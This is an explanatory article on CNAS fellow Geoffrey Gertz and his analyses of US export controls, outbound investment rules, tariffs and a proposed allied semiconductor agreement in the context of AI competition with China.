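# Geoffrey Gertz on export controls and economic security tools for AI

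## Gertz's career and the policy tools he writes about

Geoffrey Gertz is a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. He writes about economic security tools, which are trade, investment or technology rules that governments use for national security. His recent work is about US competition with China over artificial intelligence and computer chips. He writes much of it with Emily Kilcrease, a former US trade official who directs the CNAS programme on energy, economics and security. They argue for limiting China's access to advanced computing, building chip markets with American allies, and adopting policies that commercially reward AI companies for making their products safe.

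Gertz studied economics at DePauw University and earned a doctorate in international relations at Oxford. According to his Just Security author profile, *Geoffrey Gertz*, he was a fellow in the Global Economy and Development programme at the Brookings Institution before entering government. At the State Department's Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, he worked on diplomacy over digital regulation and cross-border data flows. He also served in the White House as director for international economics, a joint appointment to the National Security Council and the National Economic Council that covered emerging technology and digital policy. CNAS (2024) announced his arrival on 23 April 2024. He and Kilcrease host its podcast *Derisky Business*, whose name plays on "derisking", the policy of reducing both dependence on China and China's access to sensitive technology without ending trade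 in general.

### Why chips matter for AI

A semiconductor chip is usually smaller than a postage stamp and holds billions of components that store, move and process data, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. AI developers need great numbers of these chips. To train a model, a developer repeatedly runs batches of text or images through it and adjusts its internal numbers after each batch. The work is mostly multiplication and addition, and graphics processing units (GPUs) do it fast because they carry out thousands of these calculations at once. Running the finished model for users also takes GPUs. People in the field call this computing power "compute". OpenAI's GPT-4 took roughly 25,000 GPUs to train, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis from CSIS, another Washington think tank. The analysis also cites estimates that a single leading model could need millions of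 chips by 2030, which would make controls on chips, in effect, controls on AI.

Chips are also easier to control at the border than most other ingredients of AI. Research and code can be sent as files, whereas an advanced GPU is a physical product, and only a few firms can make it or the machines used to produce it. Hannah Kelley pointed out in CNAS's *Dual-Use Technology and U.S. Export Controls* (2023) that for its controls on China to work, the United States needed Japan and the Netherlands, where leading makers of chip-making tools are based.

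Mature chips are mainly logic chips at 28 nanometres or above, made with older manufacturing processes and used in cars, machinery and infrastructure. They play little part in training AI, but Kilcrease and Gertz write about them at length because China's share of the world market is rising.

### Telling the tools apart

Suppose a start-up in Shenzhen designs AI chips. It wants American GPUs to develop its software on until its own chips are finished, money from a venture capital fund in California, and later, American customers. A different part of the US government oversees each of these transactions.

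| Tool | What it reaches | Direction | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Goods, software and know-how | Out of the US | Commerce Department (Bureau of Industry and Security) |
| Outbound investment rules | Money, and the expertise that comes with it | Out of the US | Treasury Department |
| Inbound investment screening | Foreign purchases of, and stakes in, American firms | Into the US | An interagency committee that Treasury chairs |
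| Section 232 tariffs | Imports that threaten national security | Into the US | Commerce investigates, the President decides |
| Section 301 tariffs | Imports from a country with unfair trade practices | Into the US | US Trade Representative |
| Export promotion | American products, which it helps to sell | Out of the US | Commerce and other agencies |

### Export controls

The order for GPUs comes under export controls, which ban sending specified goods, software or technology abroad or require a licence to do so. Governments long used these controls mainly to limit the spread of missiles and nuclear and chemical weapons and, as Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* (2025) recounts, to sanction states and keep surveillance tools from repressive governments. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls "dual-use" items, those with both civilian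 and military applications, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

In the simplest case, the American seller applies to BIS for a licence to ship to Shenzhen. The outcome depends largely on the review policy for that item and country. BIS may judge applications case by case or start from a presumption of denial, which some lawyers quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) regard as "effectively barring" the export. BIS can also restrict sales to particular buyers. Its Entity List names foreign firms and people whose activities it considers contrary to US security or foreign policy, and sellers need a licence to supply them. But a list of names can miss relevant firms. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, sold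 its Honor business to a state-linked consortium in November 2020, and that Honor, which BIS never listed, resumed dealing with American suppliers. Newly founded firms won't be on the list either, which is one reason BIS also writes rules for whole technologies and countries.

Under the foreign direct product rule, the controls also apply to some items that foreign companies make abroad with American technology, software or equipment. If the start-up sends its finished design to a factory in Taiwan that uses American machines, the factory may need permission from BIS to ship the chips back.

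An export licence grants permission to export and is not a tax. The 2018 act prohibits fees in connection with licence applications, and the Constitution forbids duties on exports. Both provisions are now part of the legal argument over the Trump administration's decision to take 25 per cent on certain Nvidia chips bound for China.

BIS introduced its main chip controls between October 2022 and January 2025. On 7 October 2022 it restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had a slower link between processors (400 gigabytes a second, down from 600). The start-up could have bought these lawfully for about a year. In October 2023 BIS stopped testing link speed and instead tested total processing power and "performance density", or performance per unit of silicon area. In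 staff reactions that CNAS (2023) published that day, Tim Fist explained that the new measure would catch systems built from many weaker chips, though a designer might add spare silicon to a chip to lower its performance density. The same update required licences for sales to Chinese firms' overseas branches, so a subsidiary in Singapore would no longer have helped the start-up. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors, and added 140 Chinese entities to its list. The AI Diffusion Rule followed on 15 January 2025 and set up a worldwide licensing system. It exempted 18 close partners, capped the computing power that most other countries could buy, and kept a presumption of denial for China, Russia and North Korea. The Trump administration rescinded the rule within months and later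 approved sales of some restricted chips to China.

### Investment rules

Export controls don't stop a California fund from investing in a Shenzhen company, because the fund ships nothing there. Nor do they cover the advice and contacts that come with the money. Outbound investment rules are meant for these cases. President Biden ordered them in August 2023 after declaring a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to WITA's *U.S. Export Controls Against China* (2024), and Treasury issued the detailed rule in 2024. It bans certain American investments in Chinese chip, AI and quantum firms and requires investors to notify Treasury of others. For example, a stake in a designer of top-end AI chips is banned, while a stake in a company that designs ordinary chips would generally require only notice. Congress wrote the rules into statute and expanded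 them in late 2025, according to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026). That gives them a firmer footing than an executive order, which the next president can revoke.

Now suppose the start-up tries to acquire a small chip designer in Texas for its engineers and patents. This time money is coming into the United States, and the risk is that the buyer gains technology or control of a company. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews such deals and can demand conditions, and the President can block a purchase. In comments on the U.S.-Mexico-Canada trade agreement, Kilcrease and Gertz (2025) proposed that all three countries maintain high-standard investment screening, share information, and review investments from one another faster. The thinking is that a Chinese buyer who fails in Texas should not find an easier route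 through Ontario.

### Tariffs

A tariff taxes goods as they enter the country, so the start-up could still sell to American customers, but at a higher price. The two most relevant statutes authorize tariffs on different grounds.

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the President "adjust the imports" of a product if the Commerce Secretary finds that they threaten national security. The Supreme Court has read those words to include charging duties. Because the finding concerns a product rather than a country, the tariff can apply to Taiwanese or Korean chips as well as Chinese ones. Commerce opened an investigation into chips in April 2025. In response, Gertz and his colleague Caleb Withers warned in CNAS's *Semiconductor Imports and U.S. National Security* (2025) that higher chip prices could slow the construction of American computing capacity at a critical moment and make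 the country a less attractive place to train and run AI. In January 2026, President Trump imposed a narrow tariff of 25 per cent on certain advanced chips, exempting those for use in American data centres. If the start-up had sold its processors to an American cloud company, this tariff would not have applied.

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative investigate foreign government practices that may be unjustifiable, unreasonable or discriminatory, and impose tariffs in response. In December 2025 the office decided that China's chip policies met this standard, the legislative news site Legis1 reported. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026) puts China's announced state funding for the industry at $150 billion. A tariff on these grounds would apply to the start-up's chips because they are Chinese, even if the company had never taken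 a subsidy. The underlying complaint is often overcapacity, which Gertz defined for a reporter as "too much production and too little demand", in a remark that CNAS's *Sharper* (2024) reprinted.

The two statutes became more important on 20 February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the emergency powers act, which the President had used to impose many of his other tariffs, does not authorise tariffs.

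### Export promotion

Export promotion helps the start-up's American competitors rather than hindering the start-up directly. For example, Washington could encourage American firms to offer processors to a data-centre company in Jakarta that might otherwise buy cheap Chinese ones. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration promised to export the full American "AI technology stack" to countries that join its AI alliance. In CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), Gertz and Kilcrease divide that stack into infrastructure (chips, data centres and cloud services), foundation models, and the applications that companies build on them.

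The same paper groups export controls and export promotion together as "compute policy". Gertz and Kilcrease want most of the world's advanced compute to stay in the United States, but they also want other countries to build their AI on American infrastructure. Sending a GPU to Jakarta advances the second aim but somewhat undermines the first. They call for a balance between the two.

### Gertz's main writings

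CNAS takes no institutional positions, so its publications give the views of their named authors only. One report close to Gertz's subject, *Global Compute and National Security*, is by his colleague Janet Egan and not by him. His own main pieces since joining CNAS are these:

- **2024.** A response to a government request for comment on data-centre growth and security, with Egan, Withers and Grace Park, which CNAS's *Geoffrey Gertz* page lists.
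- **February 2025.** An essay in *Foreign Affairs*, in which Gertz and Kilcrease (2025) propose trade deals built around economic security.
- **May 2025.** The comments with Withers on chip imports and Section 232.
- **August 2025.** *Game Over*, a report that Kilcrease and Gertz (2025) wrote with other contributors.
- **November and December 2025.** The comments with Kilcrease on North American trade, then a fuller paper by Kilcrease and Gertz (2025), in *Economic Security in North America*.
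- **Early 2026.** *Trump's Plan B for Tariffs*, by Gertz alone. The summary on CNAS's *Articles & Multimedia* page describes a new set of tariffs that would mostly recreate the old ones.
- **March 2026.** A commentary in which Kilcrease and Gertz (2026) draw on a trade wargame and suggest that small coalitions, each formed around a specific problem, could grow into a wider economic order.
- **April 2026.** Comments with Kilcrease for a Section 301 investigation, which outline a binding agreement among partners on mature chips, in effect a chips club. The two develop the idea in *A Sectoral Agreement on Semiconductors*.
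- **May 2026.** *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, with Kilcrease, on how commercial incentives affect AI safety and security. They had discussed the question that March with Paul Scharre of CNAS in Derisky Business' *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026).
- **Late 2026.** *Getting U.S. Trade Deals To Spur Economic Security Co-Operation*, by Gertz alone, which cautions that a partner's binding promise to align with American measures does not guarantee that its policies will change.

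## Restricting China's access to chips and capital

A government can use an export control to deny a rival some capability, such as the compute to train advanced AI. It can also impose a control in order to trade it away later, or raise revenue by charging for permission to export. These purposes conflict, because a control denies China chips only while it stays in place. To bargain with the control, Washington must be willing to lift it, and to raise revenue, it must let companies export the chips.

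Gertz and Thomas Krueger described the shift between these uses in *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy*, their October 2025 article for Just Security. The Biden administration justified its chip controls as a way to keep advanced AI out of China's military. But Beijing deliberately mixes civilian and military research, so the controls slowed both, and allies began to suspect that Washington's real aim was commercial advantage. The second Trump administration made bargaining and revenue open aims.

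### The chip decisions of 2025

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall within the earlier limits, so this looked like an ordinary attempt to deny China computing power. Rogelberg (2025), in *Nvidia is nixing China from its financial forecasts*, put Nvidia's missed sales at $2.5 billion and its charge for excess stock at $4.5 billion, though its quarterly revenue rose 69 per cent.

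The controls on chip-design software had a different purpose. China had responded to Trump's April tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, the minerals and magnets that American carmakers and defence firms need. The two governments agreed in Geneva in May to ease their restrictions, but US officials soon accused Beijing of holding back supplies. BIS then told the chip-design software makers Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens that they needed licences for sales to China. It also restricted some jet engine technology and even ethane, which China can buy elsewhere. The letters cited military risks, but in remarks reprinted in Transport Topics' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the measures as a response to China's restrictions on rare earths. Washington lifted the software restrictions after talks in London in June, according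 to HSF Kramer's *US and China agree to framework addressing export control issues*.

Gertz commented on LinkedIn on 11 June, as details of the London deal emerged. He expected the administration to relax the software controls and wrote that he had no "strong views on whether these specific controls are important" for national security. But he was concerned that Washington had "opened the door to negotiating away export controls", and that China and others would keep pushing.

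Export controls were not completely closed to negotiation before 2025. In 2018, Trump lifted a ban on sales to the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE at President Xi Jinping's personal request, according to Transport Topics. In 2025, officials began openly making controls part of their trade strategy, but they kept the restrictions on the most advanced chips out of the London talks.

A few weeks later the administration said it would allow H20 sales after all. Many observers saw this as a concession in return for rare earths, but Chinese officials said they had not asked for it. If they were right, Washington gave up the restriction without getting anything from Beijing. In August the administration added the condition that Nvidia and AMD pay the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the arrangement a "beta test" and asked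 why the government should not expand it, while analysts who spoke to Fortune (2025) considered it a one-off. The analysts were proved wrong in December, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, with the government taking a 25 per cent cut.

BIS put the H200 decision into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. Until then, it had presumed it would deny such sales. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second (Federal Register, 2026). Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* lists further conditions, including proof of sufficient supply in the United States, independent testing there, and checks on who will use the chips, including remotely. The rule permits large sales, but BIS can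 still refuse applications.

### Which controls should be negotiable?

Gertz and Krueger distinguish "foundational" controls, which protect long-term security and should never be bargained over, from "transactional" ones, which the government adopts for leverage and can trade away. They want the administration to say publicly which controls are not negotiable, and to assure allies that it will relax controls only on goods widely available from other countries. Some older civil nuclear items and machine tools might qualify.

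The H200 fails that test. In Just Security's collection of short expert pieces, *Key Trends that Will Shape Tech Policy in 2026*, the independent chip researcher Lennart Heim called it the most powerful chip ever cleared for sale to China and wrote that Chinese manufacturers "still struggle enormously" to make advanced chips at scale. In the same collection, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment wrote that a set of security controls had become closer to a pricing negotiation with Beijing and Nvidia. Gertz had predicted roughly this in June, except that much of the pressure came from Nvidia, an American company. Huang had publicly urged Washington to reverse the curbs.

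The two authors also expect problems outside China. Japan and the Netherlands have less reason to restrict their own firms' sales if Washington may later bargain away its matching controls. Foreign customers may hesitate to build on American AI chips if the next trade dispute could cut off their supply, which would hurt the administration's own plan to export the AI stack.

Gertz and Krueger would accept a licensing fee if it were transparent and proportionate, and if Congress amended the 2018 act to allow it. The money could pay for faster licensing. Taking a share of sales, by contrast, gives the government a financial incentive to approve more chips.

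A weakness of Gertz and Krueger's proposal is that once Washington publishes a list of controls it will never trade, Beijing can reasonably treat all the others as negotiable. The list also would not bind a president who wanted to trade those controls anyway. Congress could bind him, but Gertz and Krueger address their advice on negotiable controls to the administration.

### The truce and Gertz's forecast

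The dispute escalated again on 29 September 2025, when BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List to firms at least half owned by listed companies. China responded on 9 October with rare-earth controls that also applied outside its borders, and the next day Trump threatened tariffs of 100 per cent. He and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to de-escalate. The two governments released no joint text, and Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* described the result as a tentative pause. As part of the agreement, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule.

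Gertz gave his view of the truce in his own contribution to the January 2026 collection. He argued as follows:

- Both countries escalated in 2025 and then negotiated their way back, which left a "fragile détente".
- To protect it, the administration had in effect paused new competitive measures against China. It had held back from new controls or sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage, and Commerce had withdrawn a plan to restrict imports of Chinese drones.
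- Other parts of the government could still act. Congress had just expanded the outbound investment rules. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications, had restricted foreign drones from every country, perhaps to avoid provoking Beijing by naming China.
- The truce would probably break down at some point, through miscalculation, a shock or a change in one side's interests. "Floodgates" might then open, as supporters of faster derisking tried to make up for lost time.
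- Companies should therefore not plan as if the long-term trend towards more restriction had ended.

Both countries extended the truce in November 2026. The United States extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule to 10 January 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026). China extended its side by two months on 9 November, a day before the truce was due to expire, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026).

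Gertz was also right about the administration's restraint, at least for most of the year. The H200 rule, which took effect the day CNAS posted his article, loosened controls. On 31 May BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad still needed licences for advanced chips, but Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) traces that requirement to 2023. The guidance cleared up doubt created by the end of the AI Diffusion Rule. Critics thought the restraint had gone too far, and in June Bresnick (2026) warned in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that Washington might be giving up a long-term technological advantage for short-term stability.

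### The remote access rule

The pause ended on 16 November 2026, when BIS issued a rule on renting compute. Until then, a Chinese AI company that could not import restricted chips could lawfully use the same chips remotely, in a data centre in another country. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export.

The new rule still regulates exports of hardware. An exporter needs a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that will supply a large amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a combined TPP of more than 12 million, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. An H200 has a TPP below 21,000, so it would take more than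 570 of them to exceed the threshold. A small Chinese firm could still rent a few dozen, but a developer training a leading model would exceed the limit.

*Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, calls this the biggest technology control of Trump's second term. Treasury and the National Security Council directed it. The rule also added licence requirements for five countries, mostly in South-East Asia, where the risk of diversion to China is high, and tightened limits on Chinese chip designers' access to foreign factories. A week later Commerce added seven South-East Asian entities to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company that was under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers.

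These events count against part of Gertz's forecast. He had expected new restrictions to come from Congress and the FCC, but the largest one on chips came from the executive branch. Members of Congress had introduced the MATCH Act, which would control more of the chip industry, and in late November they were coordinating three proposals, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang after Trump intervention* (2026). But these were still only proposals. BIS also issued its rule while the truce was still in effect, a week after Beijing had extended it and days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen.

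His advice to companies has held up better. A data-centre operator in South-East Asia that had built its business on Chinese customers in early 2026 would have lost much of it by the end of the year, and the rule gave affected companies at most 90 days to meet some of its requirements. Enforcement remains less certain. On 23 November Trump welcomed Huang's return as Nvidia's chief executive after a brief resignation, and said that the attorney general had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. But Orton (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* that Trump also wanted Nvidia to keep investigating its own compliance with export controls.

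### How the outbound investment rules work

While the administration was loosening some chip controls, Congress tightened the limits on capital. The investment rules that President Biden ordered in 2023 took effect on 2 January 2025. They cover American citizens, permanent residents and companies, which must also keep the foreign firms they control from making banned investments.

Treasury does not approve deals one by one, as BIS does with export licences. The investor has to find out what the Chinese company does and work out whether the rules ban the deal, require notice of it or leave it alone. When notice is required, the investor generally has until 30 days after closing. The main categories are these:

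| Field | Banned | Notice required |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Designing or making advanced chips, and the specialised software and equipment for them | Designing, making or packaging other chips |
| AI | Systems solely for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, and any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Systems trained with more than 10²³ operations, and some for uses such as hacking tools or robot control |
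| Quantum | Quantum computers, and certain sensors and networks | None |

For AI trained mainly on biological data, the ban starts at a lower threshold, 10²⁴ operations. The rules exempt most purchases of publicly traded shares and some small, passive stakes in funds, so an American pension fund can still buy shares in a listed Chinese chipmaker. These exemptions make sense for rules aimed mainly at the advice and contacts an active investor provides, but they leave a good deal of American investment unrestricted.

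The annual defence act codified the rules in December 2025. It added hypersonic systems and high-performance computing to the list of technologies, and extended the rules beyond China to Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. Treasury has 450 days, until March 2027, to write the new regulations.

Gertz's work on chips covers the outbound rules only briefly. In the January 2026 article, he lists them among derisking measures and gives the new law one sentence. He uses them mainly as evidence that Congress will act when the White House does not.

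### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Huang objects that the controls push China to build its own chip industry while American companies lose the sales. In CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, Charles Wessner and his co-authors cite Huawei as an example. The company seemed finished after the first Trump administration cut it off from American technology in 2019, but it made rapid progress in replacing that technology. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a forecast that Chinese suppliers would take half of China's AI chip market in 2026.

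In September, Wessner (2026) concluded from this in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership. He argued that Washington should therefore combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in innovation at home. This is close to Gertz's position, since he and Kilcrease also want to build up chip markets outside China.

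Defenders of the controls answer that China wanted self-reliance anyway. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the hawkish Washington think tank FDD, describes self-reliance as long-standing Communist Party doctrine that predates the chip controls. That is a fair point, but the controls could still have sped up an existing policy. According to CSIS, Chinese buyers switched to local chips partly to hedge against future controls and partly because of government pressure and better local products.

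A stronger reply is that China can want its own advanced chip industry and still struggle to build one. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* notes that in 2018 SMIC, China's leading maker of logic chips, ordered an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest circuit patterns. The first Trump administration blocked the purchase, and SMIC then spent years stuck at the 7-nanometre generation. Heim wrote in January 2026 that China's production of advanced chips was still a small fraction of that of the United States and its partners, and that the technological gap was widening. Even a 50 per cent share of the Chinese market may not indicate high output, since Chinese suppliers' share also rises when foreign chips are kept out.

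Rhodium Group published estimates on 2 December 2026 that help test the objection. It compared the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. In the looser scenario, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American compute through the large US cloud providers. In the stricter one, he enforces the remote access rule, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table shows the American lead in 2030.

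| US policy | China's chip production grows strongly | China's chip production stays weak |
|---|---|---|
| Looser | 3 times | 5 times |
| Stricter | 5 times | 17 times |

Suppose Huang is entirely right that strict controls would make Chinese chip production grow rapidly, while looser ones would keep it weak. The United States would then have five times as much compute as China in 2030 under either policy. In 2027, it would have about 12 times as much under strict controls and 7 times as much under looser ones. On these estimates, Chinese self-reliance could cancel the benefit of strict controls by 2030, but it would not make the US lead smaller than it would be under looser controls.

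The comparison leaves out Nvidia's lost sales and any retaliation over rare earths, and by 2030 the American lead might be shrinking faster under strict controls. But it also favors Huang's case by assuming that selling more to China would weaken its drive to replace American chips, which is doubtful. Rhodium Group expects Beijing to keep pursuing self-reliance even if Washington never fully commits to either policy.

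## Building a chip market with allies

Export controls limit which chips China can buy, but they don't help a factory in Germany or Texas that is losing customers to cheaper Chinese chips. Gertz and Kilcrease want the United States and its allies to respond by favouring one another's products. Their proposed "chips club" covers mature chips, which play little part in training AI. But if American industry depends on China for these chips, China can threaten to cut off the supply when the United States tightens its controls on AI chips.

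### How the proposal developed

The general idea comes from *A World Safe for Prosperity* (2025), an essay Gertz and Kilcrease published in *Foreign Affairs* days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs on Canada, China and Mexico. They called the tariffs a strategic misstep. They argued that the World Trade Organization and existing trade agreements no longer served America's main concerns, so Washington should negotiate new agreements with close partners. Members would lower trade barriers in key industries and align their export controls and investment restrictions. CNAS (2025) had made a similar recommendation on 20 January, arguing that the trading system did not distinguish enough between adversaries and close allies.

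In May 2025 Gertz and Withers applied the idea to chips in Section 232 comments that CNAS published. They recommended an agreement among countries that shared American concerns about China's role in the supply chain. Together these countries would form a market large enough to sustain competition and research spending. Gertz and Withers also warned that American defence contractors rely on ordinary commercial chips, old and new, and could suffer if prices rose suddenly.

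Kilcrease and Gertz (2026) proposed the chips club in April 2026 in *Public Comments Submitted in Response to USTR Initiation of Section 301 Investigations*, which responded to an inquiry into excess manufacturing capacity in many economies. Section 301 allows the US Trade Representative to negotiate agreements as well as impose tariffs, and they wanted it to do both. Their model was the critical minerals agreement that Washington was already trying to negotiate with its partners, which might include minimum prices and investment incentives.

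The executive summary of their later paper, *A Sectoral Agreement on Semiconductors*, as listed by CNAS, opens with the goal of reinforcing "U.S. and allied leadership in the critical semiconductor sector". That goal covers the whole industry, as the May 2025 recommendation did, whereas the April comments deal with mature chips.

### Why single out China?

China ended 2025 with a trade surplus of $1.2 trillion, its largest ever and 20 per cent more than a year earlier. The United States also runs trade deficits with allies, but Kilcrease and Gertz consider these a different problem. China has cut off critical supplies for political advantage, as it did with rare earths in 2025, and has not changed its trade practices despite years of American pressure. Allies have been willing to negotiate, and many have signed trade deals with Washington that include promises on economic security. Kilcrease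 and Gertz would therefore aim the tariffs at China and settle differences with allies by agreement.

The Trade Representative's notice defined structural excess capacity as underused capacity that government policies sustain. Chinese mature chips fit this definition poorly. Kilcrease and Gertz acknowledge that the main Chinese manufacturers run their factories at rates normal for the industry, citing research from CSIS and Rhodium Group. They also accept that much of the new production may be for customers inside China.

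They answer that a dominant Chinese share would be dangerous even if every factory were busy. China's mature chip capacity has roughly doubled since 2015, and the country accounts for more than half of the expansion planned worldwide. In electric vehicles and solar panels, Chinese firms took control of their home market and then expanded abroad. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, takes a similar view in *Filling the Foundational Chip Gap*. He expects control of these chips to give Beijing a new economic weapon unless Washington and its allies act soon.

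This is a sound security argument, but it fits poorly with an investigation into unused capacity. The earlier Section 301 case on Chinese chips offers a better legal basis, since it found that China's drive for dominance creates dangerous dependence. Kilcrease and Gertz also don't say how large a Chinese share would be too large. Governments would need to decide that before they could tell whether the club was working.

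### The side effect of equipment controls

American policy has contributed to the problem. Kilcrease and Gertz note that US and allied controls on chipmaking equipment kept China from expanding production of the most advanced chips, and that its industry then prioritized mature chips. So the controls that protect the American lead in AI computing power also steered Chinese firms towards a market where they can more easily undercut allied companies.

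The controls can't fully explain the growth of China's chip industry. The Trade Representative found that China had targeted the industry for decades, and much of the growth since 2015 came before the main controls of October 2022. Kilcrease and Gertz do not suggest dropping the controls. A chips club would deal with one of their side effects and make them easier to maintain, because Beijing would have less to retaliate with. AI companies also have a more direct interest in the club, since data centres use mature chips in their power and cooling equipment.

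### Why American tariffs are not enough

The United States charges a 50 per cent tariff on Chinese chips. A later Section 301 case added another, set at zero until 23 June 2027, when it will rise to a rate the government has not yet chosen. Kilcrease and Gertz say these tariffs have little effect because few Chinese chips come directly from China. Most arrive inside finished goods such as appliances, or after packaging in a third country, often in South-East Asia.

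Miller (2025), in *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work*, had also warned that trade data omit the chips inside imported cars and phones. He added that much of the $40 billion in chips the United States imports was made domestically, sent abroad for packaging and shipped back. A tariff on all foreign shipments would therefore penalise American manufacturers. He too recommended tariffs on Chinese-made chips and tariff-free deals with allies.

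Kilcrease and Gertz think that even if Washington managed to tax every Chinese chip, including those inside other products, the surplus would move elsewhere. In 2025 the US trade deficit with China was the lowest since China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, yet China's trade surplus with the world reached a record. Chinese goods went to other countries, whose own producers would then try to sell more to the United States. American manufacturers would be protected at home but would still lose customers abroad. The trade figures cover all goods, so they are only indirect evidence about chips, but the same could easily happen with a product traded worldwide.

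### Are the allies a large enough market?

The United States has about 8 per cent of the world's capacity for making mature chips, and Kilcrease and Gertz cite a forecast of 10 per cent by 2032, so it can't supply itself any time soon. They are more optimistic about allied buying power. The United States accounts for 25 per cent of final chip consumption and the European Union for 20 per cent, and they expect the club, with Japan and other partners, to represent a "strong majority" of consumption.

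That may be too optimistic. The two largest members would account for only 45 per cent, so reaching a majority depends on who else joins. The percentages also come from a 2021 industry report and cover chips of every kind. European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) gives a forecast that AI-related chips will make up more than 70 per cent of the market by 2030. As spending shifts towards AI, a country's share of the total becomes a worse guide to how many mature chips it buys. Even without a majority of the market, the club could be large enough to keep several factories in business, but Kilcrease and Gertz don't estimate the minimum size.

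### What members would agree to

The most limited commitment in the Kilcrease and Gertz proposal concerns government purchases. Members would keep chips made or packaged in China out of government contracts and open those contracts to one another's suppliers. Their armed forces would buy chips only from members unless no member could supply them. Starting on 23 December 2027, an existing US law will stop federal agencies from buying certain products with Chinese chips. But governments directly buy only about 1 per cent of all chips, and a government that sets unusual requirements alone may end up with inferior products or no supplier. Kilcrease and Gertz therefore want members to adopt the rules together, phase them in and review them regularly.

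Members would also limit Chinese chips in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, even when private companies own it. The worry is that someone could tamper with a chip during production so that it fails or gives an outsider remote access. Each member would need legal authority to block such imports and would promise not to use that authority against other members. The Commerce Department and the FCC already have suitable programmes but have not used them for this purpose.

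The common tariff would be the most far-reaching measure. Members would charge the same tariff on Chinese chips, including those inside other goods, and trade their own chips tariff-free. The tariff could be a percentage of the chip's value or a fixed amount per chip. Kilcrease and Gertz want Chinese chips to remain on sale without driving out everyone else's. This is milder than the plan in ITIF's *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 6* (2026), which calls for binding deals with allies that would also deliberately weaken China's strategic industries.

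On the supply side, members would tell one another about chip subsidies and government shareholdings. If a member failed to report a subsidy, the others could put duties on chips from the subsidised factory. Members would also need rules that could restrict investment in Chinese mature chip production, so the United States would have to tighten its own investment rules. Kilcrease and Gertz write that the US rules do not cover mature chip production, but this overlooks the notice requirement in those rules.

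### An illustrative example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that every washing machine needs one mature chip. A Chinese factory sells it for $1.00 and a German factory for $1.30. Manufacturers build the machines in Vietnam and sell 25 million a year in the United States and 20 million in Europe. They use whichever chip is cheaper for each market. The German factory must sell 40 million chips a year to stay open. Any tariff on Chinese chips would be 50 per cent, and German chips would be exempt.

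| Tariff policy | Chinese chip in US | German chip in US | Chinese chip in Europe | German chip in Europe | German chips sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US taxes only chips shipped on their own | $1.00 | $1.30 | $1.00 | $1.30 | None |
| US also taxes chips inside goods | $1.50 | $1.30 | $1.00 | $1.30 | 25 million |
| US and Europe both tax chips inside goods | $1.50 | $1.30 | $1.50 | $1.30 | 45 million |

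With a broader American tariff, the German factory wins its US customers but still closes. The common tariff keeps it open, but manufacturers pay 30 cents more for each chip, or $13.5 million a year, and may pass that cost on to people who buy washing machines. The Chinese factory could also win back both markets by cutting its price to 86 cents, or $1.29 with the tariff. Members would then have to raise the tariff or accept the loss.

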